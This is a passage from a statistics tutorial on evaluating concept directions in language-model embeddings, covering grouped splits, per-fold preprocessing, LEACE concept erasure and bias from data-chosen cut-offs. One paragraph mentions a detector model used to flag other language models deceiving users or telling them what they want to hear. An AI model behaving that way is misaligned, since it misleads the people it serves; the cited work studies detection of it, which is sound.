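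He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found a larger effect with single words. They studied the output layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, where each vocabulary entry has its own vector. For each of 35 categories from the lexical database WordNet, such as nouns for animals, they trained a classifier to tell the category's entries from all others. The vocabulary has separate entries for "dog", "Dog" and "dog" with a space in front. When they split the entries at random, 37% of the positive test entries had a variant of the same word in the training set.

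They repeated the analysis with all variants of a word on the same side of the split. For the fully trained model, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so that guessing gives 0.5) fell from 0.874 to 0.841. It fell by 0.060 in the larger Pythia-1B. Their main finding, that the categories emerge early in training, still held, as 34 of the 35 still became detectable within the first 1,000 steps.

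One category, nouns for relations, failed completely on the grouped split, which the median does not show. Its accuracy was 0.500 throughout training. Its 24 entries are variants of only 14 words, and He and colleagues conclude that its score on the earlier split came entirely from having variants of the same word on both sides.

### Word pairs and lexical memorisation

Pairs of words are harder to split, because two pairs can have a word in common. Much of the evidence comes from attempts to detect hypernyms, which are words for a broader kind of thing, as "animal" is for "dog". Suppose the training set contains dog–animal, cat–animal and cow–animal, all labelled positive. A classifier can learn that "animal" is usually a correct second word and accept any new pair that ends in it, without comparing the two words. Levy and colleagues (2015) called this lexical memorisation. Weeds and colleagues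 had reported similar findings the year before.

A shared word also raises the score because a vector is again multiplied by itself. If 30 of 100 positive pairs end in "animal", the average of the 100 difference vectors includes the embedding of "animal" 30 times, and each copy raises the score of a test pair that also ends in "animal". This effect can be many times larger than the effect of including the test pair itself in the training set.

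Santus and colleagues (2016), in *Nine Features in a Random Forest to Learn Taxonomical Semantic Relations*, tested for this problem with 3,200 switched pairs such as apple–animal and dog–fruit. The classifier labelled up to 100% of these pairs as hypernyms when their words had served as hypernyms in training. Adding switched pairs to the data as negative examples lowered its cross-validated score from 90.7% to 84%. After that change, it mistook only 576 of 6,400 unrelated pairs for hypernyms, so negative examples made from the same words can remove much of the problem.

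A more common remedy is to split the vocabulary instead of the pairs, so that no word occurs in both the training and test sets. This requires discarding any pair with one training word and one test word. In *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, by Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), this lexical split reduced the data from 70,679 pairs to 28,295. Splitting the vocabulary may not be enough. Vylomova and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, did so and found that the precision of their standard classifier still fell rapidly as they added random word pairs to the test set. Training on negative examples helped, but the classifier then missed more true pairs.

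The problem also affects newer language models. *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) trained a classifier to detect hypernyms from BERT's representations. As summarized in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), the classifier's accuracy was below 0.60 when both words were new but above 0.90 when only the hypernym was new, so one familiar word was enough to inflate the score.

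Cao and colleagues split by lemma in every fold, so that "bodies" stays with "body", and drop the pairs that cross the boundary. If we assign words at random to five folds, both words of a pair land in the same fold only one time in five, so a single run of cross-validation tests only about a fifth of the pairs. Repeating the run with new folds tests more of them.

*Instantiation* (2018) describes an alternative that tests every pair. It divides the pairs into many small test folds and, for each fold, removes from the training data every pair that shares a word with it. This shrinks the training set, especially when a few words such as "animal" occur in many pairs. Smaller test folds keep more training data but require more rounds of training.

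*HyperLex* (2016) reports an argument by Shwartz and colleagues that a random split is closer to normal use than a lexical split, because one or both words in a new pair are often familiar. This is reasonable if the new pairs resemble the old ones. But a classifier that relies on memory will do badly on pairs like dog–fruit, and a random split contains few of these unless someone adds them. Reporting scores on both splits shows how much performance depends on familiar words.

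The same problem can arise with numbers. He et al. asked language models questions such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?" and trained classifiers on the models' internal states to predict whether the correct answer came first. For Pythia-6.9B, they kept both orders of each pair in the same fold, but a number from a test pair, such as 64, could still appear in other pairs in the training set. The classifiers were right 86–89% of the time even on an untrained version of the model. He et al. suggest that the classifiers had learned a value for each number from its identity.

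### How many folds

With more folds, each direction is built from more items, so it is less noisy. The table applies the formulas from the previous section to the invented sentences, this time without near-copies. The last row shows the expected d on new sentences for a direction built from all the labelled sentences.

| Folds | Share of items in training | Held-out d, 20 sentences per group | Held-out d, 400 sentences per group |
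|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.53 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.68 | 1.31 |
| All items, scored on new ones | 100% | 0.71 | 1.32 |

Five folds are a sensible default. When items are few, two folds give a noticeably lower score than a direction fitted on the full data set would get. Using more than five gains little, and each test fold becomes smaller, so its score is noisier. Ten are still worth considering if the smaller class has only a few dozen items. If the items come from very few groups, such as eight authors, each group can be its own fold.

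Stratifying the folds, which means giving each one about the same share of each label, also helps. If 20 positive and 20 negative items are tested one at a time, the training set for each positive item has 19 positives and 20 negatives, and the reverse holds for each negative item. A classifier that always guesses the more common label is therefore wrong every time. Real classifiers have a similar bias when the embeddings carry little information about the label. If the labels are ratings, the researcher can sort them into bands and balance the bands across folds. Stratified grouped splits, which He and colleagues used for the vocabulary entries, assign whole groups to folds while keeping the labels as balanced as possible.

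The number of folds a rare label allows depends on how many groups it has, not how many rows. Cao and colleagues had 95,066 rows of antonyms, but these came from only 137 pairs of word meanings. The number of folds should not exceed the number of groups with the rarest label, and should preferably be far smaller, so that each test fold contains several of those groups. If a direction runs between two poles, the same limit applies to each pole, since holding out one group from a pole with three removes a third of its groups.

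Repeating the whole procedure with new random folds shows how much the score depends on the split. Hai and Li used five repetitions, and Cao and colleagues repeated theirs because rare relations made the folds differ so much. But the repetitions reuse the same items, so they are not independent. When Hai and Li treated their five repetitions as independent in tests on pure noise, at least 22% of the results were false positives instead of the intended 5%.

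### Signs of a bad split

- The held-out score is about as high as the in-sample score, although the inflation factor predicts a clear drop.
- The score is well below chance in most folds. Near-copies with opposite labels are a likely cause, and unbalanced folds are another.
- Stricter grouping changes the score by more than a new random split does.
- Many test items have a neighbour in the training set that is far closer than two unrelated items usually are.
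- An untrained model scores above chance, as in the number comparisons. A similar check is to give each word a fixed random vector and run everything again. A direction can then succeed only by recognising words from the training set.
- Some folds have no items with one of the labels, or all the items at one pole come from a single group.

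## Defining the direction inside each fold

Each fold needs its own direction, which the researcher builds as if the items in that fold did not exist. For a difference of means, the steps for each fold are:

1. Fit any preprocessing, such as standardisation, on the training items, and apply it unchanged to the items set aside.
2. Divide the training items into two groups by label, or take the two poles if the labels are graded.
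3. Subtract the negative group's centroid from the positive group's to get v, and scale it to unit length to get u.
4. Check the sign. The positive training items should have the higher average projection, and if they don't, multiply u by −1. A difference of means always passes this check.
5. Project the items set aside onto u and compare their projections with their labels.

Cut-offs that depend on the data, such as "the top third of ratings", also have to come from the training items, as the next section explains.

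Here are the six food words again, in three folds with one sweet and one unsweet word each:

| Words set aside | Direction from the other four | Projection of the sweet word | Projection of the unsweet word |
|---|---|---|---|
| honey, garlic | (0.71, 0.71) | 7.8 | −1.4 |
| cake, bread | (0.87, 0.50) | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| melon, milk | (0.79, 0.61) | 3.6 | 5.0 |

The average gap between the sweet and the unsweet word is 4.9, compared with 5.0 in sample. The inflation factor predicted a drop to about 3.7, but that is an average over many possible samples, and the gap in a sample of six words can easily be well above or below it.

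Radzikowski and Chen follow these steps with ten folds and repeat them 20 times with new random folds. Of the textures they tested with yes-or-no labels, hardness had the highest in-sample d (1.26), ahead of moisture (1.17). On held-out ingredients, moisture (1.00) scored higher than hardness (0.84). In-sample scores can therefore mislead about which of two concepts the embeddings separate better.

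### What else to refit

The direction is rarely the only thing that a researcher estimates from the data.

| Quantity | Where it should come from |
|---|---|
| Scaling each embedding to length one | Nothing to fit, since it uses only the item itself |
| Mean-centring | Training items, though it often makes no difference |
| Standardisation | Training items |
| Whitening | Training items, preferably many more than there are dimensions |
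| Leading components to remove | Training items |
| Regularisation strength | Fixed in advance, or chosen within the training items |
| Sign of a direction found without labels | Training labels |

Mean-centring subtracts the average embedding from every item. This moves both centroids equally, so v stays the same. Every projection in the fold shifts by the same amount, which leaves AUC, Spearman correlation and Cohen's d unchanged. Centring does matter if the researcher compares items by angle or scales them to length one afterwards.

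Standardisation also divides each dimension by its standard deviation. If a test item has an extreme value in some dimension, including it when calculating the standard deviation makes that value look less extreme. When the mean and standard deviation are calculated from ten items, none of those items can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, but a new item can be any distance from it.

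Whitening, which rescales the space so that the embeddings vary equally in every direction and their dimensions are uncorrelated, can do far more damage. Suppose a researcher whitens 40 sentence embeddings in 768 dimensions, training and test items together. Because there are no more items than dimensions, whitening makes all the items perpendicular to one another. The concept direction is a weighted sum of training items, so every test item has a projection of exactly zero, whatever its original embedding. Subtracting the mean first gives the same result. The training items still separate perfectly under any labels.

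Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, proved a version of this for neural networks with a fully connected first layer. In their image experiments, linear models and small networks did no better than chance on test items after whitening when there were fewer items than dimensions. When the whitening was computed from the training items alone, the models generalised somewhat, but less well than without whitening. They suggest that milder, regularised whitening may avoid most of the harm.

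Some researchers delete the few directions along which embeddings vary most, hoping to remove style or word frequency and keep meaning. If the test items help determine these directions, deleting them tends to remove more irrelevant variation from the test items than from new ones, which makes the score too high.

Regularisation strength, the size of the penalty on a classifier's large weights, is usually chosen by how well the classifier predicts labels, so tuning it on the test items introduces selection bias. The simplest protection is not to tune it. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026), a study of a protein-structure model, uses one fixed strength throughout and refits the standardisation in each training fold. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) instead sets the strength on separate calibration items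 and freezes it before testing. The discussion of layer choice covers tuning by an inner round of cross-validation.

A principal component, such as the one for the ten gender pairs, has no natural sign. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) points each such direction from the average real sample towards the average computer-generated one, so Cohen's d between the two groups cannot be negative. This is harmless in a description but would be misleading in a test. Suppose each test fold has four positive and four negative items, and the researcher flips the direction whenever the fold's AUC is below 0.5. A meaningless direction would then have an average AUC of 0.675. Setting the sign from the training labels instead keeps the average at 0.5.

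*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), on emotions in a speech model, refits both the scaling and the projection in every fold and keeps each pair of speakers on the same side of the split. *Blind Source Separation Can Distort Behavior and Connectivity Analyses of Calcium Transients* (2026), on recordings of brain activity, repeats every decomposition, clustering and component selection in each fold. It also discards 14 frames on either side of each test block, because neighbouring moments in a recording are related.

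### Why preprocessing without labels can bias the score

Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, showed that preprocessing can bias the test error even if it never uses the labels. When the data are preprocessed before they are split, the test items help to shape the transformation, but new items do not. The preprocessed test items are therefore no longer typical of new items, and the error on them can be too low or too high. This contradicts the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, which advises that a researcher may select the dimensions with the highest variance before splitting the data, because this step doesn't use the labels.

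In one of their examples, the test error is too low. Items belong to 20 equally common categories, each with its own value, and the task is to predict an item's value from its category. Before testing, the researcher merges every category that occurs only once in the whole data set into a "rare" class, for which the prediction is always zero. With 20 training items and one test item, the test item counts as one occurrence of its category, so a single match in the training set keeps that category out of the rare class. A new item was not part of that count, so its category must already occur at least twice in the data set. By their formula, the average error is 0.36 on the test item and 0.72 on new items, on a scale where always predicting zero gives 1. These figures assume no noise in the values. When they added noise, the test error was sometimes too high instead.

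Selecting the highest-variance dimensions using data that included the test items made the estimated error too high. A test item with an extreme value in some dimension raises that dimension's variance and makes the dimension more likely to be selected. The selected dimensions therefore tend to contain unusually large values for the test items, and these values multiply any error in the regression weights. In simulations with 100 and 1,000 dimensions, test items had a higher average error than new items in every setting. With some sample sizes, the researcher would have rejected a useful model because it looked worse than always predicting zero.

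For a simplified version of this example, Moscovich and Rosset proved that the bias disappears as the number of items grows and the number of dimensions stays fixed. If the number of items stays fixed and the number of dimensions grows, the bias increases without limit, roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of training items. A few dozen labelled sentences with hundreds of coordinates each are closer to the second case. But these results are for regression errors and can't be used to predict how much an AUC along a concept direction would change. The bias in the AUC could be negligible. Refitting the preprocessing in each fold avoids the bias with little compute, and is easier than estimating how large the bias is.

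Preprocessing the full data set before cross-validation is common. Moscovich and Rosset found 20 papers with cross-validated predictions published in *Science* over a year and a half, and seven of them did this. They also cite a 2015 study of gene data by Hornung and colleagues, in which reducing the data to principal components before the split made the cross-validation results too optimistic, while a common normalisation method had little effect.

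### A score from a space fitted on all items

Researchers sometimes fit the preprocessing on all the data and say so, which lets readers interpret the score. Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *ParaGeo*, studied how a speech model represents ways of speaking, such as "high pitch" or "hesitant tone". They asked the model to speak eight sentences in 80 ways each and kept 590 of the recordings. They subtracted each sentence's average representation from the representation of every recording of that sentence, then reduced the results to 16 dimensions.

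Liu and colleagues tested this 16-dimensional space by holding out one sentence at a time, computing a centroid for each way of speaking from the other seven sentences, and matching each held-out recording to the nearest centroid. This identified the exact way of speaking in 9.49% of cases, compared with 1.25% for shuffled labels. They computed the centroids from training sentences only but fitted the 16 dimensions on all eight sentences. They acknowledge this and leave fitting the dimensions on training sentences to future work.

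The comparison with shuffled labels is still fair, because the preprocessing ignored the labels and was identical for the real and shuffled ones. The fitted dimensions also can't be the source of the result, since accuracy was 11.69% without them. The 9.49% applies to someone who has many recordings of the new sentence in different styles (here about 74 per sentence) and works in a space that those recordings helped define. It does not estimate accuracy on a single recording of a new sentence, because that recording would be its own sentence average, and subtracting the average would leave nothing.

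### Two fitted stages need three sets of items

If a researcher deletes a concept direction from the embeddings and then trains a classifier to check whether any trace of the concept remains, they need one set of labelled items to estimate the direction and a separate set to train the classifier.

The simplest deletion replaces each embedding x by x − (x · u)u. On the items that defined u, this makes the two centroids identical, because v was the whole difference between them. On new items the groups differ by δ, and the deletion removes only the part of δ that lies along u. The share of its length that survives is about

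√(1 − 1/F)

where F is the inflation factor. For the invented sentences, that is 87% with 20 sentences per group and 36% with 400.

If the classifier trains on the same items used to define the deleted direction, it finds no difference between the groups and performs at chance on a separate test set. The test measures this classifier's accuracy correctly, but it does not show that the concept is gone, since a classifier trained on fresh items might find it. The analysis therefore needs three disjoint sets: one to define the direction, one to train the classifier and one to test it.

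Reusing items can also make a second stage overconfident. Suppose that stage fits a curve that turns projections into probabilities. With 20 invented sentences per group, where the inflation factor is 4, the curve would be about four times too steep.

The best-known deletion method is LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure". Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under the usual measures of error, exactly when all the groups have the same centroid. LEACE makes the centroids equal while moving the embeddings as little as possible:

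erased x = x − W⁺PW(x − average embedding)

Here W whitens the embeddings, P keeps only the part that varies with the labels, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. For two groups, P keeps a single direction. In a test on BERT embeddings of short biographies, logistic regression could no longer recover a person's gender after the erasure.

A linear score can rank the groups even when their centroids are equal, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. For example, if the positive items project to 3, 3, 3 and −9 and the negative items all project to 0, both groups average 0 but the AUC is 0.75.

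The larger problem is that the guarantee holds only for the data the researcher uses to compute the averages and covariances. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, tested LEACE with three disjoint sets. They used BERT embeddings of the same kind of biographies and recordings represented by the speech model HuBERT. The last column below is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

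| Concept | Accuracy before erasure | Accuracy after LEACE, on unseen data | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, BERT | 99.1% | 58.6% | 53.5% |
| Gender, BERT fine-tuned to predict professions | 96.1% | 68.5% | 53.5% |
| Speech sounds, HuBERT | 87.8% | 29.6% | 7.8% |
| Speakers, HuBERT | 79.9% | 54.4% | 2.7% |

Every concept became partly detectable again on unseen data. About a ninth of the above-chance accuracy remained for gender in the original BERT, and two thirds remained for speakers. When Naowarat and colleagues fitted LEACE and the classifier on the same recordings, speaker accuracy fell to 2.7%, exactly chance. The test recordings were separate in both cases, so an ordinary split into training and test items would have missed the problem.

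But the speaker result has a second cause. In the three-set version, LEACE was fitted on 40 people who did not appear in the other two sets, so it had to remove differences between voices that were not in its fitting data. Fitting it on 1,172 speakers and removing the same number of dimensions, 40, still left accuracy at 39.7%. Removing 500 of the 768 dimensions lowered accuracy to 6.9%, but errors in recognising speech sounds rose from about 12% to 17%.

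The choice of direction mattered even more than the choice of data. For gender in the original BERT, deleting the plain difference of means did as well as LEACE, at 58.6%. Deleting a logistic regression's direction left nearly everything, at 98.7%. A classifier's direction can be enough to detect a concept even when other directions carry much of the same information.

Three fixed sets waste data when there are few items. In five-fold cross-validation, a researcher can use three folds to define the direction, one for the second stage and one for testing, and rotate the roles. When the second stage needs only projections, an inner round of cross-validation within the training items uses the data more fully. It projects each training item onto a direction defined without that item, so the second stage can learn from all the training items.

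### What to do with k directions

For new texts, the researcher should compute a direction by running the same steps once more on all the labelled items, rather than use any of the five fold directions. Averaging the fold directions has no advantage. For a difference of means with equal folds, the average of the arrows v, before scaling, is exactly the arrow from all the items. Scoring the labelled items on the averaged direction would therefore give an in-sample score again.

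It is still worth reporting how closely the fold directions agree, usually as the average cosine between pairs of them. For the six food words, the three cosines are between 0.96 and 0.99. But any two training sets have most of their items in common, so the directions partly share the same noise. If the labels are meaningless, the average cosine for a difference of means is still about

(k − 2) / (k − 1)

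which is 0.75 for five folds and 0.89 for ten. With 20 invented sentences per group and five folds, the formulas from earlier give a cosine of 0.80 between folds, although each fold's direction has a cosine of only 0.46 with the true one. With 400 per group, the folds agree at 0.96. A value near the floor is therefore a warning, however high it looks. A value well below it may mean that signs have flipped between folds or that a few extreme items dominate.

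The held-out score evaluates the procedure for finding a direction, not the final direction itself. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved this for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise. For a given set of inputs, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. It estimates the average error of models that the same method would produce from other samples. Cross-validation may therefore not reveal that a researcher happened to get a poor direction. The proof doesn't cover differences of means, but the distinction applies to them too, since nobody has tested the final direction on items left out of its calculation.

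An accurate report would say that "difference-of-means directions built from about 32 sentences of this kind reached an average AUC of 0.68 on held-out sentences", and then supply the direction built from all 40 sentences for later use. To score one particular direction, the researcher has to permanently exclude some items from building it, so the score depends on a small test set. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, reduce this uncertainty by combining the model's own test score with scores from other random splits. In one of their settings, which used bicycle rental data with 80 training items and 220 test items, the combined estimate was typically about 6% closer to the truth than the test score alone.

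## Recomputing thresholds in each fold

An analysis of a concept direction can use two kinds of threshold. A grouping boundary sorts items by a measured quantity before the direction is computed, for example when the foods in the lowest and highest thirds of protein content become the two poles. A decision cut-off turns a projection onto the direction into a yes or a no. Both should be set using only the training items. Including the test items when setting a grouping boundary usually does little harm, but choosing a decision cut-off on the test items makes the accuracy look too high, sometimes by a lot.

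### Boundaries that decide who defines the direction

Here are twelve foods with invented numbers. A researcher wants to hold out chicken and build a protein direction from the other eleven.

| Food | Protein (g per 100 g) | Embedding | Third, using all twelve | Third, without chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0 | (0, 2) | low | low |
| carrot | 1 | (1, 0) | low | low |
| potato | 2 | (2, 1) | low | low |
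| rice | 3 | (1, 1) | low | low |
| milk | 4 | (2, 3) | middle | middle |
| peas | 5 | (1, 5) | middle | middle |
| tofu | 8 | (3, 4) | middle | middle |
| bread | 9 | (1, 8) | middle | **high** |
| egg | 13 | (5, 3) | high | high |
| almonds | 21 | (4, 5) | high | high |
| cheddar | 25 | (6, 4) | high | high |
| chicken | 31 | (7, 2) | high | held out |

With all twelve foods, the upper tercile boundary (the value that separates the highest third from the rest) is 10.3 g. Without chicken, the boundary falls to 8.7 g under the interpolation rule that most software uses, and bread moves into the high group.

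Suppose the researcher sorts the foods into thirds before setting chicken aside. The high pole is then egg, almonds and cheddar, with centroid (5, 4). The low pole's centroid is (1, 1), so the direction is (0.8, 0.6) and chicken projects to 6.8. If the researcher instead sets chicken aside first, bread joins the high pole and moves its centroid to (4, 5). The direction becomes (0.6, 0.8), and chicken projects to 5.8. The low pole's centroid projects to 1.4 in both cases, so the leak puts chicken one unit further from it.

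This leak is much weaker than including chicken in the centroid. Neither direction is computed from chicken's embedding, so chicken's projection doesn't include its deviation multiplied by itself. Chicken affects the direction only through its protein value, which determines whether bread counts as a high-protein food. The leak can raise or lower chicken's projection. If chicken's embedding were (2, 7), for example, the leak would lower its projection from 6.8 to 5.8.

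With many items the leak is usually negligible. If the folds are random, the share of a pole that changes when we recompute a tercile boundary is on average about

1.1 × √(f / n)

where n is the number of training items and f is the share of all items held out. With 712 foods, the number that Radzikowski and Chen matched to laboratory measurements of nutrients, and ten folds, this is 1.4%, or about three foods in a pole of 214. With 57 items it is 5%, or about one item in a pole of 17.

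I expect the leak to matter in three situations. One is a small data set, like the twelve foods, where a single item makes up a quarter of a pole.

Tied ratings can also cause problems. Suppose 21 sentences have whole-number ratings, with ten rated 3 or lower, five rated 4 and six rated 5. The researcher calls a sentence positive if its rating is above the median, which is 4, so only the six sentences rated 5 are positive. If the researcher holds out one of those six, the median of the remaining 20 falls to 3.5 and all the 4s become positive too. The training set now has ten positive sentences, compared with five under the old median. Recomputing the median removes the leak, but "positive" then means different things in different folds. A fixed rule such as "rated 4 or higher" avoids both problems, as long as the researcher chose it without looking at how well it worked.

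Ties at zero cause a similar problem. If 40% of foods contain no sugar, the lower tercile boundary is zero, and the "lowest third" contains either no foods or 40% of them, depending on whether the code selects values below the boundary or also includes values equal to it.

The third case is skewed measurements, especially when the boundary is an average. Suppose nine peppers have heats of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 and 250 thousand Scoville units (the standard scale for chilli heat), and "hot" means hotter than average. The average is about 32 thousand, so only the hottest pepper qualifies. When that pepper is held out, the old boundary leaves no hot peppers to define the direction. Recomputing the average from the other eight lowers the boundary to about 4.9 thousand, and four of them count as hot. Boundaries based on rank, such as terciles and medians, are much less sensitive to extreme values.

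Recomputing the boundary takes one line of code, so researchers have little reason to work out whether the leak matters. If the score compares only low and high items, they should also use the training boundaries to decide which held-out items count as low or high, and leave out those in between. A Spearman correlation with the protein values themselves requires no boundary for the held-out items.

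### Why the best cut-off looks too good

For the six food words, a natural decision cut-off is 3.9, halfway between the two groups' average projections. It classifies four words correctly and misclassifies melon and milk. A researcher who tries every cut-off will find that 2 gets five right, including melon, but the only evidence for choosing 2 over 3.9 comes from these same six words.

Trying every cut-off on the test items and reporting the best result introduces selection bias, even if the projections are held out. If the projections are pure noise, the best cut-off for 20 positive and 20 negative test items will classify 59% of them correctly on average, although no cut-off can do better than 50% on new items. With 200 of each, the figure is 53%.

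Medical researchers have studied this problem in detail, because many diagnostic tests return a number that a doctor has to turn into a yes or a no. They usually report sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears. They often choose the cut-off that maximises the Youden index, sensitivity + specificity − 1.

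Leeflang, Moons and colleagues simulated studies that choose the best cut-off from the data and measure accuracy on the same patients (*Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff*, 2008). When the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, studies of 40 people reported about 90% for each, and studies of 200 people reported about 86%. The shape of the distribution of test results had little effect on the bias. Leave-one-out cross-validation, a smoothed curve and an assumed distribution all reduced the bias, but they did worse when their assumptions were wrong.

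Real data show the same pattern. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) pooled data from 44,503 people in 100 studies, treated them as a population and drew 1,000 random samples of each of several sizes. Choosing the best cut-off in each sample exaggerated sensitivity, especially in small samples, while estimated specificity stayed within one percentage point of its true value. Sensitivity was probably affected more because only 10% of the people had major depression, an imbalance that is also common in concept labels. A sample of 100 then contains about ten cases, so one or two lucky classifications change the sensitivity considerably.

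The best cut-off also varies from sample to sample. Levis and colleagues cite an earlier study of a postnatal depression questionnaire in which it ranged from 5 to 17 points across samples of 100 people, and from 8 to 13 across samples of 1,000. Estimated sensitivity was too high by an average of 7 percentage points in the smaller samples and 1 point in the larger ones. A cut-off taken from a small study may therefore be a poor choice, and its reported accuracy may be too high.

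### Choosing a cut-off on the training items

The remedy is to choose the cut-off using only the training items in each fold, then apply it unchanged to the held-out items. Each fold needs its own cut-off because a projection of 3.9 on one fold's direction may not mean the same as 3.9 on another's.

There is a complication when the groups differ in size, because the in-sample inflation shifts the smaller group's projections more. Take the invented sentences again (tr Σ = 0.6, ‖δ‖² = 0.02), but with 10 positive and 390 negative training sentences. Before we divide by the length of v, and measuring from the average new negative sentence, the expected positions are:

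- training positives: 0.02 + 0.6/10 = 0.08
- training negatives: −0.6/390 = −0.0015
- new positives: 0.02
- new negatives: 0

The midpoint between the training groups is 0.039, almost twice as far out as the average new positive. If the noise is equal across 60 dimensions, this cut-off correctly classifies only about a quarter of new positives. The held-out accuracy is still a valid measure of this procedure, even though the procedure works poorly.

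Choosing the cut-off by inner cross-validation, as described in the previous section, fixes this. The midpoint is then near 0.01, which correctly flags about 64% of new positives and wrongly flags about 36% of new negatives.

A few extra labels can also be enough to set a cut-off. In *Detecting Statements in Text*, Chausson and Ross (2024) used a language model to score how strongly a text supports a claim, such as "Greenland is gaining ice". They found that a single cut-off of 0.5 did not work well, so they set a separate one for each claim. Their method starts by treating every cut-off between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A person labels the text whose score is nearest the median of this distribution, and the method shifts probability towards higher cut-offs if the text does not support the claim, or lower ones if it does. These steps repeat until, for example, 95% of the probability lies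 within a range of 0.10. The same approach should work for projections once they are rescaled, but the texts labelled this way belong with the training items.

### What a fitted cut-off gained in practice

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of setting a cut-off for Jev, a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a text by giving probabilities. The paper uses Jev to detect failures in other language models' output, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. Choosing a cut-off for these probabilities raises the same problem as choosing one for projections.

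Their measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are truly positive) and recall (another name for sensitivity):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of positives the detector flags, FP the number of negatives it flags, and FN the number of positives it misses. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and does not count negatives that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. For the six food words, F1 is 0.67 at a cut-off of 3.9 and 0.86 at a cut-off of 2.

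| How the cut-off was set | Median F1 over 31 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Default of 0.5 | 0.706 |
| Fitted on 10 labelled items | 0.793 |
| Fitted on 20 labelled items | 0.797 |
| Two-fold cross-validation | 0.822 |
| Fitted on the test items | 0.849 |

Fitting the cut-off on the test items appears to raise the median by 0.143, whereas cross-validation raises it by 0.116. Up to about a fifth of the apparent gain therefore comes from fitting and testing on the same items. The share may be smaller, because two-fold cross-validation chooses each cut-off from only half of the items. Ten labels are enough to get most of the real improvement.

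The effect of fitting a cut-off varied widely between benchmarks, which the medians don't show. On four benchmarks whose labels came from simple rules, Jev ranked items well but gave them low probabilities, and fitting the cut-off by cross-validation raised the median F1 from 0.535 to 0.906. On the eight benchmarks with the most carefully checked labels, fitting had no clear benefit, and a cut-off fitted on ten items typically lowered F1 by 0.025. A default cut-off that already works can be better than one fitted on very few items.

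F1 also depends on how common the positives are. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of positives, p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). On one benchmark where 82% of the items were positive, this gives 0.901, the same F1 that Jev reached with a cross-validated cut-off. Guo and colleagues found four benchmarks on which the fitted cut-off did no better than flagging everything. An F1 score is hard to interpret without this baseline. The F1 of 0.67 for the six food words is no better than the score from calling all of them sweet.

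### When AUC is the better score

AUC is usually the better choice for testing whether embeddings contain information about a concept, because that question doesn't require yes-or-no decisions. AUC needs no threshold, so it avoids the selection bias from fitting one, which is a real advantage with only a few dozen items. It also doesn't change merely because positives are more common in one data set than in another.

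But a high AUC does not guarantee good decisions. Jev had a median AUC of 0.963 on the four rule-labelled benchmarks, but a median F1 of only 0.535 at the default cut-off. A direction applied to a new kind of text can have the same problem. If every projection rises by the same amount, the AUC among the new texts stays the same, but the old cut-off flags too many of them.

AUC also doesn't show how many false alarms to expect when positives are rare. The direction built from 400 invented sentences per group has a held-out AUC of 0.82. If the projections follow bell curves, one cut-off gives a sensitivity and specificity of about 74% each. Among 10,000 new sentences of which 100 are positive, that cut-off would flag about 74 positives and 2,600 negatives, so only about 3% of the flagged sentences would be positive. Anyone who plans to use a direction as a detector should report precision and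 recall at a cut-off chosen on training items, along with the share of positives they expect in use.

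## Scoring every held-out item and combining the folds

Once each fold has its own direction, the researcher must decide which held-out items to score and how to combine the folds' projections into one number. Both choices can change the result considerably, even if no information has leaked.

### Define on the extremes, score on everything

Items at the two ends of a scale make good poles. Suppose the labels follow a bell curve and the embeddings shift steadily as the label rises. Narrower poles lie further apart, which increases ‖δ‖², but they contain fewer items, which increases c. By the earlier formulas, the ratio of ‖δ‖² to the noise term c · tr Σ is largest when each pole holds about 27% of the items. The ratio is within about 2% of this maximum when each pole holds a third of the items, but only about three quarters of it when each holds a tenth. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005)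 recount in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* that statisticians found the same figure for the best size of two groups to compare when detecting a correlation, and that it became known as the "twenty-seven per cent rule".

Scoring only the held-out items with extreme labels makes the agreement between labels and projections look stronger than it is across the whole range. The table assumes that labels and projections are both normally distributed, with a true correlation (Pearson's r) of 0.30, and the direction is the same in every row.

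| Held-out items scored | Correlation | AUC, upper group against lower |
|---|---|---|
| All (for the AUC, split at the median) | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Outer thirds | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Outer quarters | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Outer tenths | 0.49 | 0.78 |

The correlation rises because dropping the middle spreads out the labels without making the projections any more accurate. If p is the share of items in each tail, x the cut-off in standard deviations and h the height of the bell curve at x, the variance of the labels grows by the factor

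k = 1 + xh/p

and the correlation r becomes

r′ = r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r²)

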